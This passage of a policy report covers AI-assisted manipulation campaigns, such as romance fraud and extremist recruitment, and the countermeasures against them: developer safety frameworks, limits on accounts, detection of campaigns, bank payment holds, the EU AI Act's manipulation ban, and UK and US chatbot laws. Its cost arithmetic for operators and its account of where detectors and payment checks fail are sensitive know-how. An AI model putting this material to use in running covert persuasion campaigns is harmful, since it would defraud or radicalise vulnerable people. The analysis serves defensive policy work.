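Because the threshold covers only "severe" harm, a model that helped a few hundred fraudsters, or contributed to one attack, might never reach it. In April 2026 Google introduced lower thresholds for significant harm that falls short of severe, but it has not set one for manipulation. Google may also judge a release acceptable partly because rival models are just as capable and less well protected. One more such model does make little difference, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework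 v3.1*, a commentary on the changes, objects that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

According to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google tests its safeguards on terrorism and child safety separately from manipulation. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues measured only a general ability to manipulate, so passing Google's manipulation tests would not show that a model refuses to recruit terrorists.

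OpenAI also used to track persuasion in its main safety framework, but moved it out in April 2025 (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The updated framework prioritises risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion didn't meet, but the last seems likely, since persuasion is usually gradual. The company would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that this meant OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before releasing them.

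OpenAI's choice is defensible. A test on paid volunteers provides little evidence about lonely people or month-long deceptions, whereas the company's investigators found a working fraud, the fake dating agency in Indonesia. But investigations start only after an operator has begun contacting people, and they can't cover open-weight models. Everyone else can at least learn from a pre-release test that models of a certain kind have become more persuasive.

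Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with California's law on frontier AI and other regulations. Its separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy addresses dangers that the company treats as potentially catastrophic. According to Anthropic's July 2026 summary, that policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not manipulation.

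The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks to assess. It also states that following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

### Limiting first contact

Every campaign that contacts strangers needs accounts, and a platform can make accounts scarce whatever model the operator uses. Suppose a platform closes an account after 20 unsolicited messages, and a replacement costs $1. Each approach then costs 5 cents, and an operator who gains $2,000 from each success breaks even if one person in 40,000 pays. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $50, each approach would cost $2.50, and the operator would need one person in 800 to pay. An extremist group with $10,000 to spend on accounts could then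 approach 4,000 people instead of 200,000.

These prices are invented, but they illustrate why limits on bulk accounts could achieve more than making models more expensive. Such limits also affect every operator, including those using open-weight models. They burden people who have no identity documents and people who need anonymity, such as dissidents and those hiding from a violent partner. A platform could reduce this burden by requiring identification only from accounts that message many strangers.

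In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo proposes a more radical rule. Governments would ban AI agents from contacting people first, even for benign purposes, and from running invented personas on the open web. Platforms would link each persona to a real person, and developers would stop their agents from opening social media accounts, sending unsolicited messages or posing as humans.

The great advantage of Yeo's rule is that a platform could block an account simply because a machine was writing to strangers, without judging what the messages mean. The opening messages of a romance fraud are friendly small talk, which moderation tools failed to recognise as fraud in the tests by Gressel and colleagues. Criminals would ignore the law itself, so the benefit would depend on how well platforms could tell automated accounts from human ones.

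A complete ban would also stop useful messages, such as a bank's warning to customers about a fraud or a health service's check on people living alone during a heatwave. Police personas such as Overwatch would need an exemption, as would any prevention service that approached people at risk. A narrower rule might ban only undisclosed agents, or only those that try to persuade. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) gives some support to banning only persuasive agents. People in the US and UK found political outreach less acceptable, and a greater threat to their freedom, when it tried to persuade them. In the US, though, persuasive outreach did not clearly reduce their willingness to take part.

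The larger weakness of a rule on first contact is that targets sometimes make contact first. The fake dating agency advertised and waited for men to reply, and users installed the fake dating apps themselves. These are the best-documented cases of automated deception, and the rule alone would have stopped neither, though Yeo's ban on invented personas might have covered both. An operator could also pay people to write the opening message and then let a chatbot take over. Yeo's proposal is therefore strongest against the campaign he had in mind, in which agents search for susceptible strangers and approach them.

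### Finding campaigns that are under way

Once the conversations have started, the operator's account usually reveals more than any single message. An affectionate conversation looks ordinary on its own, but it is unusual for one account to run 200 invented people who all mention an investment in the third week. Google DeepMind lists monitoring, account moderation and user verification among the safeguards it might apply to a model that reached its manipulation threshold.

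Manipulative campaigns are hard to detect because they are rare. Attacks are harder to predict, because a future attacker may give only one sign, which may be ambiguous. Suppose 100 of a provider's million business accounts run manipulative campaigns, and a detector catches 95 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the honest accounts, investigators will have to sort through about 5,000 false alarms. A detector that looked at whole accounts might do much better, because campaign operators repeat themselves. If its false-alarm rate were 0.01 per cent, roughly half of the flagged accounts would be running campaigns.

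Providers are most likely to wrongly flag legitimate businesses, such as companion apps and counselling services, that hold many intimate conversations as these campaigns do. Closing such an account could suddenly cut off thousands of users who are attached to the service. A human investigator should therefore review the account before the provider acts, which means that employees will sometimes read private conversations. Reading only a sample of the conversations or automated summaries of them reduces the intrusion but doesn't remove it.

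An AI company sees the text its model writes but often can't see who receives it. The platform can, but it may not know that a model wrote the text. In *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) recommend routine channels through which AI companies and social media platforms can share warning signs, with contributions from researchers and people who work in violence prevention. They say existing groups could host these channels, including the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. They also argue that general safeguards miss a lot, because many look for notorious names and slogans, explicit incitement or talk of weapons. Sharing warnings is also risky, because a mistaken one could get an innocent customer banned by several companies at once.

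Platforms that wait for users to complain will miss the conversations in which the operator is most successful. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) announced the first of X's quarterly reports to the British regulator on how X handles suspected hate and terrorist content that users have reported. Such reports can show only whether a platform responds properly to the complaints it receives.

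### Delaying the payment

Banks can stop a fraud after every earlier defence has failed, and they don't need to know whether a person or a machine wrote the messages. They can check that the name on an account matches the intended recipient, ask what a payment is for, or hold it for a few days, which gives a frightened or infatuated customer time to talk to somebody else. A bank had saved the retired doctor in Heiding and Lermen's phishing test from an earlier scam.

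British law gives banks a financial reason to stop fraudulent payments. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. They may also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. The reimbursement rules do not cover international payments or money that victims first move into their own cryptocurrency account, as happens in many romance-baiting frauds.

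False alarms also harm honest customers, for example by delaying a house purchase or an urgent transfer to a relative. Customers can defeat the check by lying about what the payment is for, and fraudsters coach them to do so. Most importantly, a campaign that aims at violence may involve no payment by the target. The nearest equivalent is a shop refusing to sell a weapon or a dangerous chemical, but an attacker who uses petrol or a kitchen knife would not face such a refusal.

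### Helping the target

An operator's own chatbot will not try to dissuade its targets, so advice to make chatbots calmer and more critical mainly helps people in reinforcement cases. It could still interrupt a campaign indirectly, because someone who doubts an online friend's investment tip may well ask an ordinary chatbot about it, and a frank answer could end the fraud.

Dukić and colleagues recommend that companies do more than refuse to answer or close the account when a user seems to be moving towards violence. A blocked user can go to another chatbot, so blocking may only postpone the harm. They want companies to have documented procedures for reviewing worrying conversations, with advice from mental health and safeguarding specialists, and ways of referring people to help before danger is imminent. They also want the law to state when a company may or must tell the authorities about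 a credible and imminent threat of serious harm. They suggest learning from the rules on when clinicians may break confidentiality, although AI companies are not clinicians and know much less about the person.

Referral would be hard to do at scale. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. At that rate, a service handling a million conversations a day would identify more than 3,000 such conversations daily, far more than human counsellors could take on. The threshold for referral would have to be much higher, and would miss some people. If users believed a chatbot might report them, those most in need of help could also stop confiding in it or move to one that doesn't report users.

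Dukić and colleagues propose independently evaluated trials in which chatbots, under human supervision, help prevention services with simple tasks such as calming a conversation or sorting requests for help. The best evidence for this approach is indirect. Chatbots have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months, but the participants were volunteers, and nobody measured whether they became less likely to hurt anyone.

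To test directly whether a prevention chatbot reduces violence, researchers would need about 47,000 people who endorse violence in each of two groups. That assumes one in 1,000 of them would otherwise act, the chatbot halves that rate, and the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. More realistic trials could measure whether people accept a referral, attend the first meeting or keep talking to a counsellor. McCauley's suggestion that efforts to prevent action may work better when they leave opinions alone is another reason for modest aims. A chatbot may do more good by persuading an angry man to wait a week and ring his brother than by trying to change his views.

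Operators of a prevention chatbot also need to tell users what it is and what it is for. If a government agency used chatbots posing as friends to make people's opinions less extreme, it would be running the same kind of covert campaign as the recruiters, though for a better purpose. If the targets found out, this could confirm their existing suspicion that the government was secretly manipulating them.

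### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

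Neither ban covers every attempt at manipulation. The first applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Both require the system to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That harm may fall on someone other than the person the chatbot influenced, such as the victim of an attack. Intent to manipulate is not always necessary, because it is enough that the system has the effect of distorting behaviour in this way.

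The Act does not quantify significant harm. Its introductory text mentions important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and says that harm can build up over time. A romance fraud that takes somebody's savings would surely qualify. A month of conversation that leaves a man hating migrants but not acting on it is much less certain to qualify, as is a chatbot that leaves thousands of users slightly lonelier.

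The vulnerability ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Many of the people an operator might find easiest to influence are lonely, recently bereaved or newly divorced, and none of these conditions clearly falls into those categories. The ban on deceptive techniques probably protects them better, since an operator who poses as a friend is deceiving them whatever their circumstances.

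Article 5 is more likely to restrain companies than gangs, because a company selling a manipulative companion app in Europe would have a great deal to lose, while a fraud compound in Myanmar has no European turnover to fine. Dukić and colleagues point out that most other chatbots fall into the Act's lower-risk categories, where providers mainly have to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

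### Standalone chatbots in the UK

Britain's Online Safety Act requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including terrorist material. It covers a chatbot only if the chatbot searches the internet, lets users share content with one another or produces pornography, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026). A standalone chatbot that only talks to its user therefore generally falls outside the Act. Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

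Parliament has given ministers the power to close this gap but, as of early December 2026, they have not used it. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, lets them extend the online safety rules to AI services to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI in serious offences. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) describes a consultation that opened on 8 December and closes on 26 January 2027, with regulations due later that year. Companies that failed to comply could face fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), ministers are asking how to close the gap, not whether to, and the risks they want to address include fraud and terrorist content.

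In March, some members of the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) reports, but the government preferred regulation. Baroness Kidron, who led the effort, complained in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) that the government's very broad power was "not matched by substance". By contrast, Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer, argued in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* that chatbots would need their own rules, added to a law that was already too prescriptive.

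Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) points out that the new power concerns only illegal material, while chatbots can also produce content that is dangerous but legal. For example, a chatbot breaks no law by agreeing with a user every night that a secret elite is replacing the population. Dukić and colleagues want regulators to consider how a whole conversation develops, but such a rule would be hard to write without also catching a chatbot that lets someone complain about politics.

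The gap matters less for an operator-run campaign than for reinforcement, because an operator who contacts people through a social network is using a service the Act already regulates, whatever software writes the messages. Regulating standalone chatbots would mainly affect the companies behind apps such as Replika and Arya.

### American laws on bots and companions

New York and California both have laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might mistake it for one. Companies must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and give extra protection to users they know are children.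 The California law lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Both laws are aimed at companies that openly offer companionship. They focus on users who might harm themselves and include little about users who might attack someone else. An operator who poses as an invented person would break the disclosure rules, but those rules are unlikely to deter someone who is already committing fraud.

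An older Californian law applies more directly to automated targeting. Since 2019 it has banned using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law might well cover a bot posing as an investment adviser, but it would not cover one posing as a friend to encourage violence, because it mentions only commerce and elections.

### Who is liable when no human speaks to the victim

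If an operator runs the campaign, there is a person to prosecute. Someone who sets up a chatbot to cheat people out of their savings commits fraud, just as if they had done it by letter. The main difficulty is finding the operator, who may be in another country. It is less certain that terrorism offences would apply. Prosecutors could argue that an operator who deliberately configured a chatbot to encourage attacks was encouraging them through a tool, but a court would have to accept that the operator was responsible for sentences they had never seen.

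When there is no operator, responsibility might lie with the company that trained the model, the company that turned it into a product, the app store that distributed it or the user. Dukić and colleagues argue that developers and distributors will have little incentive to invest in safeguards until the law settles who is responsible. US courts are dealing with the question mainly in lawsuits over suicides. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.ai after her teenage son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and treated the app as a product for some of the claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The Gavalas family's lawsuit against Google involves similar questions.

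A lawsuit over an attack on a stranger would be even harder to win. The victim never used the product, and the company would argue that the attacker's decision broke the causal link between the chatbot and the injury. The victim's lawyers would have to show that the violence was foreseeable, for example because the company had already flagged the conversation. The risk that flagged conversations would be used as evidence against them could give companies a reason to monitor users less closely.

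The European Union is making it easier to bring claims against software companies. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless, although they must still show that the defect caused the harm. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so a victim might have nobody to sue if the operator used such a model and could not be found.
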